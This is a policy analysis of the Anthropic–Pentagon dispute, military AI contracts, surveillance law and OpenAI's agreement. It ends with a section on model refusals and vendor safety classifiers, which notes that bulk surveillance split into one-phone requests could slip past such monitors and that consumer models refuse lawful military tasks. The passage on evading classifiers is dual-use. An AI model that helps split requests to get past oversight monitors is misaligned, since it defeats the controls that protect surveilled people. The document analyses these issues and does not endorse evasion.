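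A later account is more damaging to the officers involved. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. If the sources are right, the software flagged the problem and people went ahead anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

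None of these accounts establishes that Claude proposed the school as a target or handled the data about it. Other models were running in Maven, and court filings in June revealed that the military had used a government version of xAI's Grok there during the war. Minab is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of language models, though it is stronger evidence that a human making the final decision does not prevent a terrible mistake.

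Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the school strike, but he thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision", and said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" (quoted in Paul, 2026, *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls*). The Next Web objects that he could not know whether a human had made the decision if he did not know how the military had used the model. This is a fair criticism of his certainty, but his conclusion is probably correct, because the reports describe a strike on coordinates that military staff had prepared and could have checked, and none describes a weapon choosing the school by itself.

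The strike also tests the department's promise to take responsibility. Hegseth promised a thorough investigation in March, but by 10 June the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July critics were still asking it to release the findings. Without those findings, neither Anthropic nor the public can tell whether a model contributed to the error or what the department has changed since.

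Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have required a different procedure. Even if Claude had proposed the school as a target and an officer had approved it after a few seconds, that use would not have violated the limit.

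## Surveillance of Americans and the gaps in the law

Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance because Amodei feared what AI could piece together from records that the government can already buy, a concern that more reliable models would not resolve. CBS News reported that during the February talks Michael offered to "put it in writing that we're specifically acknowledging" the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans. The value of that offer depends on those laws, which restrict wiretapping and military policing much more tightly than the purchase and analysis of commercially available information, the personal data that brokers sell.

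The New York Times reported, citing people briefed on the talks, that Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). But the company wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, Hegseth's team was ready to drop qualifiers such as "as appropriate" from its drafts but still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans. Anthropic was apparently willing to rely on existing law for data governed by a statute and a court, but wanted a contractual limit for data without those protections.

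### The Fourth Amendment and phone locations

Under the Fourth Amendment, police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge issues after finding probable cause. But since the 1970s, courts have generally held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a business, such as a bank.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to phone locations, holding that the government conducts a search when it obtains seven days of a person's location records from a wireless carrier. The Court extended this holding on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, a bank robbery case in which police had Google identify phones that were within 150 metres of a credit union. Six justices agreed that this was a search, although a company held the data and police looked at only two hours of it. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion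 gives "a protest march" as an example of a place that officers could examine in retrospect with such records.

In both cases the government compelled a company to hand over data. *Surveillance for Sale* (Criminal Legal News, 2026) points out that neither case decided whether an agency may buy the same data. *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) had called this an open question after *Carpenter* because the Fourth Amendment "does not regulate open market transactions".

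Kagan's wording gives some support to each side. Early in the opinion, she writes that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", which describes compulsion. In her conclusion, she writes that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" location records, which a buyer also does. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that payment should make no difference. If people do not give up their privacy by using a phone normally, they can hardly lose it because an agency paid a broker. Government lawyers could reply that brokers also sell to private customers, so the agency learns only what those customers could learn.

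The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) took the government's side of this argument in a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. The agency wrote that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data for intelligence, CyberScoop reported. Szymanski, an Army major, explains that the agency considered *Carpenter* limited to law enforcement. That view has some basis, since the Court expressly declined to consider techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. *Chatrie* was another police case, so the agency could keep its position until a court rejects it.

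That could take years. Laperruque and Ringrose note that agencies buy data in secret, so the people affected rarely learn of a purchase they could challenge. They also note that the police obtained the *Chatrie* warrant seven years before the ruling. Challenges to military surveillance can also fail because the plaintiffs cannot show a specific harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), civilians sued over the Army's monitoring of lawful political activity. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they had not shown a specific harm beyond the discouraging effect of knowing that the Army was watching.

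### What FISA covers, and its lapse in 2026

Congress passed FISA in 1978 to regulate electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Its Title I generally requires the government to show a special court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for an individual order when the target is a foreigner abroad. The court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year, and agencies then require American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target communicates with an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI and other agencies can search the collected data for Americans' communications without a warrant.

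Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. If Congress has not renewed the section by then, agencies will generally need an individual order under Title I for each target.

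The government says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on information from Section 702. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the section before the new Congress takes office. Wyden opposed renewing it without major reforms. Privacy advocates have long wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

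None of this would stop an agency from buying location data from a broker. FISA covers interception and compelled disclosure, and a purchase normally requires neither. The Pentagon must follow search procedures that the surveillance court has reviewed when it runs a model over Section 702 material, but FISA requires no court review of a search when it runs the same model over purchased data. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to close this gap and add the warrant requirement.

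### The military's internal rules and the Posse Comitatus Act

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA does not reach. It allows intelligence agencies to collect information about US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents, only in listed categories. One category is publicly available information, which the Pentagon's 2016 manual for its intelligence agencies defines to include information that the public can get "by subscription or purchase". Under that definition, a data broker's file can count as public, like a newspaper, although it is debatable whether this includes files sold only to governments.

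The manual also sets limits. An agency must reasonably believe that it needs the information for an authorised intelligence mission. If the collection involves a large volume of Americans' data or especially sensitive data, the head of the agency or a delegate must decide whether to approve it and whether to add safeguards. Agencies may not collect information on US persons solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as peaceful protest. A 1980 directive similarly bars Pentagon offices outside intelligence from acquiring information about people solely because they lawfully oppose government policy.

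The executive branch can change these limits on its own, as it can with Directive 3000.09. The president can amend the order, and the department can rewrite the manual with the attorney general's approval.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Soldiers therefore cannot ordinarily arrest civilians or search their homes. The act does not ban the military from gathering intelligence for its own purposes, and courts have generally allowed indirect help to the police. A separate law lets the military give police information collected during its normal operations. The act also does not apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command, and the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops to enforce the law in some emergencies.

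### A protest in a purchased file

Suppose a defence intelligence office buys a file of phone locations from a data broker. About 5,000 people have protested outside a military base, and the file covers 2,000 of their phones. An analyst selects those phones, and an AI model links them to names and other records and writes a profile of each owner.

The DIA memo shows that such a purchase is realistic. According to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data by Buying It* (2021), DIA funded another agency to buy location data that was not separated by country. DIA then moved the American records into a separate database, which analysts needed permission to search. They had received it five times in two and a half years.

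A broker's file usually identifies each phone by an advertising number instead of a name. To get the name, the model can find where the phone spends most nights and match that address to property or voter records. The phone's location during working hours may reveal an employer, and regular visits may reveal a church or a clinic. According to Gizmodo's *U.S. Intelligence Admits It Hoards Data on Americans*, an expert panel convened by the Director of National Intelligence cited a newspaper investigation that found it took only minutes to identify people this way.

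The table separates uses that are clearly allowed at each step from those that are disputed or forbidden.

| Step | Clearly allowed | Disputed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the file | Locations of foreigners abroad, for an authorised mission | Americans' locations without a warrant | Americans' locations solely to monitor a protest |
| Selecting phones at the protest | A search within a valid court order | A search for a security threat without an order | A search solely to see who protested |
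| Linking phones to names | Checking public records on a suspected foreign agent | Using purchased locations to identify Americans | Linking solely to identify protesters |
| Writing profiles | A file on a suspected agent's foreign contacts | A file that mentions the protest as part of a wider inquiry | A file kept only to record that someone protested |
| Acting on the profiles | Warning police of a threat found in normal operations | Giving police a list of who attended | Troops arresting protesters without legal authority |

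The prohibitions in the first three rows come mainly from the Pentagon's own manual. The fourth also rests on a statute, the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The act allows such records when the person consents, when another statute expressly authorises them, or when they are for authorised law enforcement. The Posse Comitatus Act would make the law enforcement exception hard for most military offices to use.

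The second column of disputed uses matters most in practice, because an office rarely has only one purpose. The office could say it was protecting the base if protesters had blocked the gate, or looking for foreign influence if one organiser had met a foreign diplomat. The ban on collecting information "solely" to monitor protest would then no longer clearly apply, and department lawyers would decide whether the search was proper. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the vendor would have little ground to object. Anthropic's limit would have barred the bulk search whatever its purpose, because the office had no individual reason to suspect most of the 2,000 people.

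Agencies have also argued that advertising numbers make the data anonymous. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) contends that buying locations tied to these numbers instead of phone numbers raises no Fourth Amendment concern. Laperruque and Ringrose call this claim "spurious". *Chatrie* also counts against it, because Google had withheld names until the last stage of its disclosures and the Court did not exempt the earlier stages. But ICE can still argue that it bought the data rather than compelling anyone to provide it.

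### The argument that cheap analysis changes what the law permits

Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* quotes a statement in which Amodei wrote that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. He argues that cost used to protect people where the law did not, because an agency could lawfully obtain scattered records about millions of people but could not afford to have someone read and connect them.

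Some invented figures for the protest example illustrate the difference. If an analyst needs half an hour to trace each phone and write a profile, 2,000 phones take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. An office would probably do this only for a serious threat. If a model does the same work for ten cents a phone, the whole job costs $200, and the office could repeat it after every protest without any change in the law.

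The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Chatrie*, repeating an earlier observation that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". People could reasonably expect the police not to record all their movements, and the Court held that a new technology should not take that expectation away. Courts can therefore treat a fall in the cost of a search as legally important, though not every cheap search is unconstitutional.

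Intelligence officials had accepted much of the premise before the dispute with Anthropic began. According to The Washington Times (2023), the director's panel wrote that purchased data covers "nearly everyone" and is so sensitive that agencies once could have obtained it, "if at all, only through targeted (and predicated) collection". "Predicated" means the agency first needed a factual reason to collect information about the person. ODNI (2024) later warned that data that seems harmless on its own can raise significant privacy concerns when combined with "increasingly sophisticated analytic tools".

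The claim that no one foresaw bulk purchases of personal data when the rules were written is weaker for some rules than for others. When the executive order was issued in 1981, hardly anyone could have imagined that phones would record their owners' movements every few minutes. But the 2016 manual explicitly mentions purchased information and requires extra review for large or sensitive collections, so the Pentagon evidently knew by then that agencies could buy personal data in bulk.

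The bigger change since 2016 is in how much an agency can learn from one approved search. DIA's count of five searches is low, but it does not include how many people each one covered. A rule that requires permission for every search protects the public less if a single search can produce thousands of profiles. A limit on the number of people searched, or on profiles written without individual suspicion, would address the change more directly.

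Automated analysis also has legitimate uses. It could help find a foreign agent who is tracking American soldiers through their phones. The argument therefore supports limits on bulk analysis of Americans but not a general objection to using AI for intelligence.

### The department's assurances and existing oversight

Parnell denied on the department's behalf that it wants mass surveillance of Americans, but his denial may not cover the analysis of purchased data. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Gizmodo that the department was contracting to buy Americans' location data, and that this was technically legal. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* reports that US agencies, including the department, have bought data from brokers, and that the government increasingly uses AI to analyse such data at scale.

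Michael's offer to acknowledge the surveillance laws in writing would have added little protection. The department already has to obey those laws, and they do not clearly prohibit it from buying Americans' data. A contract adds protection only if it restricts something the law permits, which is why the extra surveillance wording that OpenAI obtained in March matters.

Officials can also point to oversight by the intelligence agencies' own lawyers, inspectors general and civil liberties officers, and by committees in Congress. DIA's separate database is evidence that internal rules can restrain analysts. However, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023), the director's panel found that the agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types it included or what they were doing with it. Inspectors cannot reliably review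 purchases that the agencies have not recorded. The agencies also had no common position on *Carpenter*.

One of the panel's three recommendations was to catalogue the data (Pompilio 2023). In May 2024 ODNI issued a framework that asked agencies to document their purchases of sensitive data and protect that data better, but did not require them to get a warrant. The framework may have improved the agencies' records since the panel's report, but it is another internal policy that the executive branch can change.

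Oversight of Section 702 is easier to assess than oversight of purchased data because the government publishes figures for Section 702. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 figure was slightly higher than the 2024 one. The public knows about DIA's five searches of purchased data because Wyden asked about them.

### Senator Warren's letters

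Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has tried to get similar information about AI. On 23 March 2026 she released letters to Hegseth and OpenAI's Sam Altman, asking both to reply by 6 April. She wrote that the department appeared to be pressuring companies into providing "the tools to spy on American citizens" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk*, 2026).

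Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on 6 July, after the department had announced its agreements with eight companies. She complained that it had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems, and asked for their full text. She also asked whether the department:

- uses or plans to use AI to analyse bulk datasets that contain data on US nationals;
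- buys bulk commercial data, such as phone locations, and uses AI to analyse it;
- uses or plans to use AI to choose US nationals as targets for surveillance.

She asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. MeriTalk reported that the chief executives of seven technology companies received letters on the same day. In separate letters, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) asked AI companies whether the models they supplied to the department had been trained or tested for bulk surveillance of Americans.

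Warren asks good questions in her letters, but the letters are weak evidence of what the department does. She also describes its purchases of Americans' data as "incidental collection", a term that normally refers to communications an agency picks up while targeting someone else. But an office that buys a file on American phones has acquired that data deliberately. A direct answer to her question about commercial data would establish whether the use Anthropic feared was already happening, planned or only possible. Her party was in the minority, however, so she could not compel the department to answer.

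### Leaving the gap to Congress

The department's best reply is that elected lawmakers should decide which data the government may buy and analyse. Justice Samuel Alito made a related point in his *Chatrie* dissent: the Court's earlier decisions had left legislatures with "primary responsibility" for regulating new investigative technologies. Congress can hear from intelligence agencies and privacy advocates, set different rules for different kinds of data and apply them to all vendors. Anthropic's limit applied only to Claude, so the department could still buy the same data and analyse it with another company's model.

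Many critics of the department also want Congress to act. Laperruque and Ringrose think legislation would be faster than litigation, and they support a bill to stop agencies from buying data to get around the Fourth Amendment. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that Anthropic would probably have been "far more comfortable" selling to the military if Congress had set rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

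The disagreement is about what a vendor may do until Congress changes the law. Wyden told Gizmodo that the government should not build AI profiles from purchased data about Americans, whatever the "current, outdated laws" permit. A company that agrees with him can decline to supply the model without claiming any power to make law. Congress may take a long time to act. It has known about DIA's purchases since January 2021, and civil society groups were still asking it to regulate them in November 2026.

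## OpenAI's agreement: limits defined by existing law

On 27 February 2026, the day the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks. It accepted the general permission that Anthropic had refused, in a contract that also names laws and policies that already limit the military. OpenAI published several of the clauses, and a lawsuit later produced a partly redacted copy of the amended agreement, so this is the best-documented "any lawful use" contract.

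### The published clauses

The wording comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The opening clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, the military's operational needs and established protocols for safety and oversight. Each of the other clauses sets a limit and ties it to existing rules.

| Subject | Limit | How far the limit reaches |
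|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct" them | Only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model may not take them over | Only where the same rules require a human to approve them |
| Weapons testing | AI in weapons "must undergo" rigorous testing | As in Directive 3000.09, cited with its date of 25 January 2023 |
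| Intelligence work | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | As consistent with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other named authorities |
| Domestic law enforcement | No use of the system | Except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit |

The weapons clause is narrower than the red line OpenAI announced with it, which rules out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The clause applies only where an existing rule requires human control, but Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control. If the department approves a weapon that attacks without a further human decision, the clause may not prohibit using the model to direct it. The clause would still prohibit an officer from letting the model pick targets for a weapon that the department had approved only as semi-autonomous.

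The intelligence clause left a different gap by covering only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left out the location, browsing and financial records that brokers sell. EFF, a digital rights group, also asked what "unconstrained" means "and according to whom". The word implies that some monitoring is acceptable if it is constrained.

After public criticism, Altman approached Michael to rework the contract, and on 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through the purchase or use of commercial data.

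### "Consistent with applicable laws"

Suppose a defence office wants the model to search a purchased file of Americans' phone locations. If "consistent with applicable laws" only reinforces the prohibition, the office must obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, so the search could breach the contract even if it is legal. If the phrase is instead a condition, the contract forbids only the surveillance that the law already forbids, and the search could go ahead once the department's lawyers had approved it.

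Tillipman finds the sentence ambiguous on its own but leans towards the weaker reading. She notes that the rest of the agreement defines its limits by reference to authorities that the Pentagon interprets and applies.

The amendment's second sentence counts against her reading. The department has bought Americans' data for years and considers this lawful. If the amendment prohibited only illegal surveillance, its words about commercial data would have almost no effect, and courts usually prefer an interpretation that gives each phrase some effect. OpenAI therefore has a decent argument that it obtained a limit on the use of purchased data that the law does not impose.

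OpenAI and the Pentagon may have understood "lawful" differently when they signed. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a member of the public that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called this false and cited the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases. If Mulligan believed what she wrote, OpenAI may have thought its original clauses already covered such data.

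### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

An analyst might run the same file through the model to look for foreign agents. The model would have to compare everyone's movements, and it might return the names of forty Americans who crossed paths with a suspect. The department could say it was looking for foreigners and learned about the Americans incidentally. OpenAI could answer that the office deliberately analysed thousands of Americans' records, regardless of whom it was looking for.

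The published text does not settle this, because it does not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Tillipman warns that without a definition that covers foreseeable incidental results, the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* raises the same concern about large datasets. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the qualifier was a "get out of jail free card".

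Some qualifier of this kind is reasonable because analysts can't know in advance that every record in a foreign dataset belongs to a foreigner. An absolute ban would put the department in breach over one misidentified phone. Tillipman suggests controls that regulate incidental results. The contract could, for instance, require analysts to hide Americans' names until a reviewer approves their release.

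Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, sees a bigger problem in the word "surveillance". He doubts that the Pentagon would apply it to a model that builds dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral witness, because he co-founded a political spending group that Anthropic partly funds. But intelligence officials have relied on narrow meanings before. In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "Not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden a few months later showed that it did so routinely.

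### First interpretation and late remedies

The department's lawyers will usually interpret these words before anyone else can. Altman accepted much of this when he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." According to a CNBC report that The Intercept cites, he also told them Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the contract. At least one official read the contract broadly from the start. University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026) mentions a State Department official who wrote that it permits "all lawful use".

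OpenAI can contest an interpretation only if it learns of the use. It has a better chance of learning than Anthropic had, because it planned to place security-cleared engineers with the government, but it is uncertain whether they will see the relevant work. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a national security lawyer consulted for the post was very sceptical that the department would keep OpenAI staff meaningfully involved in sensitive operations.

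OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI (2026) later described a milder response in a letter of 12 May to the human rights organisation Amnesty International, writing that it would "work with the Department to remediate" any noncompliant activity it found. That may be the sensible first step, but it depends on the department agreeing that something went wrong.

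If it doesn't agree, the dispute procedure depends on the form of the contract. HigherGov, a contracting database, reproduces a June 2025 notice describing OpenAI's original award as a prototype other transaction agreement. The February document appears to amend that award. If so, OpenAI has only whatever procedure it negotiated, which nobody has published.

Damages would be a poor remedy in any case. Contract law normally compensates a party for its own losses, and OpenAI might lose nothing if the military used its model to watch Americans. The people being watched would be harmed, but they did not sign the contract and probably could not enforce it. This leaves OpenAI's safety stack, the technical controls it runs around the model, as the only protection that could stop a use before it happens. Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion and calls it odd that OpenAI has not shown the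 provision that would let it block a lawful use.

### A worked example: the department rewrites its weapons policy

The department was already under orders to update Directive 3000.09, so a dispute over which version applies is easy to imagine. Suppose that when OpenAI signed, department policy required an operator to select targets for a certain class of armed drone boat, and the directive required realistic testing of the boat's software. In 2027 the department issues a new directive that drops both requirements for boats operating far from civilian shipping, then asks OpenAI's model to direct those boats.

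OpenAI has said publicly that later legal or policy changes would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Mulligan wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed to "date stamps" in the text.

The department replies that "lawful" means lawful on the day of use. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) supports that reply with a long line of Supreme Court cases. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), the Court refused to enforce a railway's promise of free travel for life to a couple after Congress banned free passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised savings institutions favourable accounting treatment that Congress later abolished. The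 institutions' contracts required them to follow "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld read the decision as applying those words to future laws too.

These cases show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but OpenAI doesn't need its contract to do that. The railway could not keep its promise without breaking the new statute, whereas the department could easily keep a stricter promise to OpenAI. The new directive would permit the boats to attack without an operator, but it would not require anyone to use OpenAI's model in them. *Winstar* helps the company somewhat, because the government could change the rules but was still liable for breaking its contracts. OpenAI's case depends on whether the parties adopted the old policy as a standard of their own.

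OpenAI can plausibly claim that its agreement preserves the current testing requirement even if the directive changes. The clause cites the directive by date and says that AI in weapons "must undergo" testing, which sounds like an obligation. Howard and Versweyveld think the clause merely describes the directive. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that specific clauses tend to prevail over general ones, but sides with Carson, who thinks that a reference to a named policy follows its latest version unless the contract explicitly says otherwise.

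OpenAI has a much weaker case for insisting on a human operator. The human-control clause applies where department policy "requires human control", in the present tense and without a date. The date in the testing clause may hurt the company, because it suggests that the drafters knew how to tie a clause to a specific version of the policy and did not do so for human control. OpenAI could therefore be entitled to insist on testing the boats but not on having a person select their targets.

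Even if OpenAI won on both points, it would only restore the 2023 policy, under which senior officials could have approved the boats as autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, the department would be applying its own reading, so the boats might go to sea before anyone ruled on the contract, unless OpenAI could block the request or withdraw the model in time.

Contract language can address this problem. Howard and Versweyveld describe "freezing clauses", found mainly in international investment agreements, which state that only the law in force at signing applies. The experts they asked had never seen one in federal procurement, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the government. A freezing clause could also leave the vendor with weaker limits, since a later statute might be stricter. If Congress banned agencies from buying Americans' location data, an ordinary reference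 to "lawful purposes" would immediately exclude those purchases. A better option for a vendor is to list the restrictions it wants and add that the customer must also obey any stricter law passed later.

### Does the structure protect as well as a veto?

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Its best evidence is that Anthropic had explicit bans but no technical means of enforcing them. thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* disagrees, describing classifiers that could refuse requests to Claude Gov, but the district court's account that Anthropic's monitoring could not block anything is better evidence. If OpenAI's controls work as the company describes, modest limits that it can enforce at the time of use may protect people better than strict limits that it can't enforce.

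The structure also addresses much of the argument from civilian authority, because OpenAI leaves legislators and officials to decide what is lawful. It avoids a standoff in which the department takes the work to a vendor with no limits. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

OpenAI's argument from cloud deployment is less persuasive. The company says that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the contract does not allow. Astral Codex Ten responds that a model in a data centre could steer a weapon remotely, much as a human pilot steers a drone. Enemy jamming would make that impractical for some weapons, but not for others.

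Critics thought the original clauses added almost nothing to existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said the only real restriction beyond obeying the law was following department policy, which the department can change "whenever it wants". Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the text after the general permission "window dressing", and Carson agreed.

They were largely right about autonomous weapons, except mainly on the dated testing clause. But they were commenting on the February wording, and the March amendment may restrict the analysis of purchased data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks reportedly failed. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Other explanations fit at least as well. Officials may have found a ban on "intentional" surveillance easier to accept than Anthropic's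 wording, or they may have feared losing a second supplier within a week. In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren asked whether the department had given any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. An answer would help distinguish between these explanations.

### What remains unpublished

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that the outlet obtained in a lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The records include the amendment of 27 February. A visible clause places OpenAI engineers with the military and allows them to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, but the government redacted an entire section headed "System Oversight".

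That section might set out how OpenAI monitors the system, or how the department monitors OpenAI. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks, so this is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight.

The February amendment also has a section on testing and refining models for national security, but The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the section's text is entirely redacted. An earlier version in the same release mentioned refusal rates, but OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft. A Justice Department lawyer promised to supply the correct document but did not say when.

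It is also unclear whether the March wording was ever signed. Axios saw the text but reported on 3 March that the parties had not formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the company's restrictions are "reflected in our signed agreement", which could refer to the March sentences or only to the February clauses.

OpenAI has also said the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services. Neither of the two published sentences mentions those agencies, and Carson did not believe that the contract contained the exclusion. Mulligan told one questioner that she was not "obligated to share contract language". Altman described the exclusion as something that a "follow-on modification" could lift, so even if it is in the contract, the two parties could agree to remove it without telling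 anyone.

Several other missing terms could change how the published ones work. A definition of "applicable law" could settle the dispute over versions in OpenAI's favour, and a definition of "surveillance" could close the gap that Carson describes. The full contract might establish which clause prevails when two conflict and whether OpenAI may suspend service during a dispute. Warren also asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May matched those of 28 February.

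## Model refusals and the "minimal refusal rates" document

OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", but that permission does not guarantee that the models will comply with every lawful request. A vendor is obliged to supply such a model only if another term requires it, such as a description of what the vendor must deliver or a ban on discretionary refusals like the one in the draft terms for civilian agencies.

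The companies' deals suggest that the parties negotiate permission to use a model separately from whether the model will comply with requests. When Google accepted "all lawful use" on classified networks in April 2026, it also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, described the same commitment in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The department would have had little need for that commitment if permission for all lawful use already obliged a vendor to make its model comply.

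OpenAI describes the opposite arrangement, in which it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical controls it runs around the model. Hours before the company announced its deal, Altman told employees that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to a source and a meeting summary cited in Goldman (2026), *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. OpenAI has not published a clause containing this commitment.

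President Trump's June memorandum may have weakened OpenAI's position because it prohibits material modifications that the government has not approved. A refusal already in the model at delivery is not a modification, but a filter that OpenAI tightened during an operation might be.

### Where refusals come from

Developers write usage policies for customers, but they also decide how the model itself should behave. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) calls these decisions a model behaviour policy and says their effect on the model generally goes well beyond that of the usage policy. A model can therefore refuse a request that neither the contract nor the usage policy forbids.

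Some refusals come from training. In a common method, people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If they prefer a refusal to a request for help with an attack, the model learns to refuse similar requests, though the similarity may be superficial. The model usually cannot check who is asking. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT would not help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That refusal is sensible for a member of the public, but it would frustrate an officer planning lawful strikes.

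Other refusals come from filters in a vendor's safety stack, which are separate programs that read the request or the answer and block it. OpenAI says running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that the military does not cross its red lines.

How well this works depends on the information available to the classifier. It could probably detect a request to track a named American. Bulk surveillance would be harder to detect if an analyst looked up one phone at a time, because each request might resemble an ordinary investigation. The system would have to compare many requests to find the pattern. A classifier also can't determine from the text of a request whether an officer has really approved a target.

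Anthropic has no such control over Claude Gov once the government deploys it. But Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court the Pentagon can test the models before deployment. Officials can therefore look for unwanted refusals before relying on the model, although no test will cover every request.

### Two measurements with very different results

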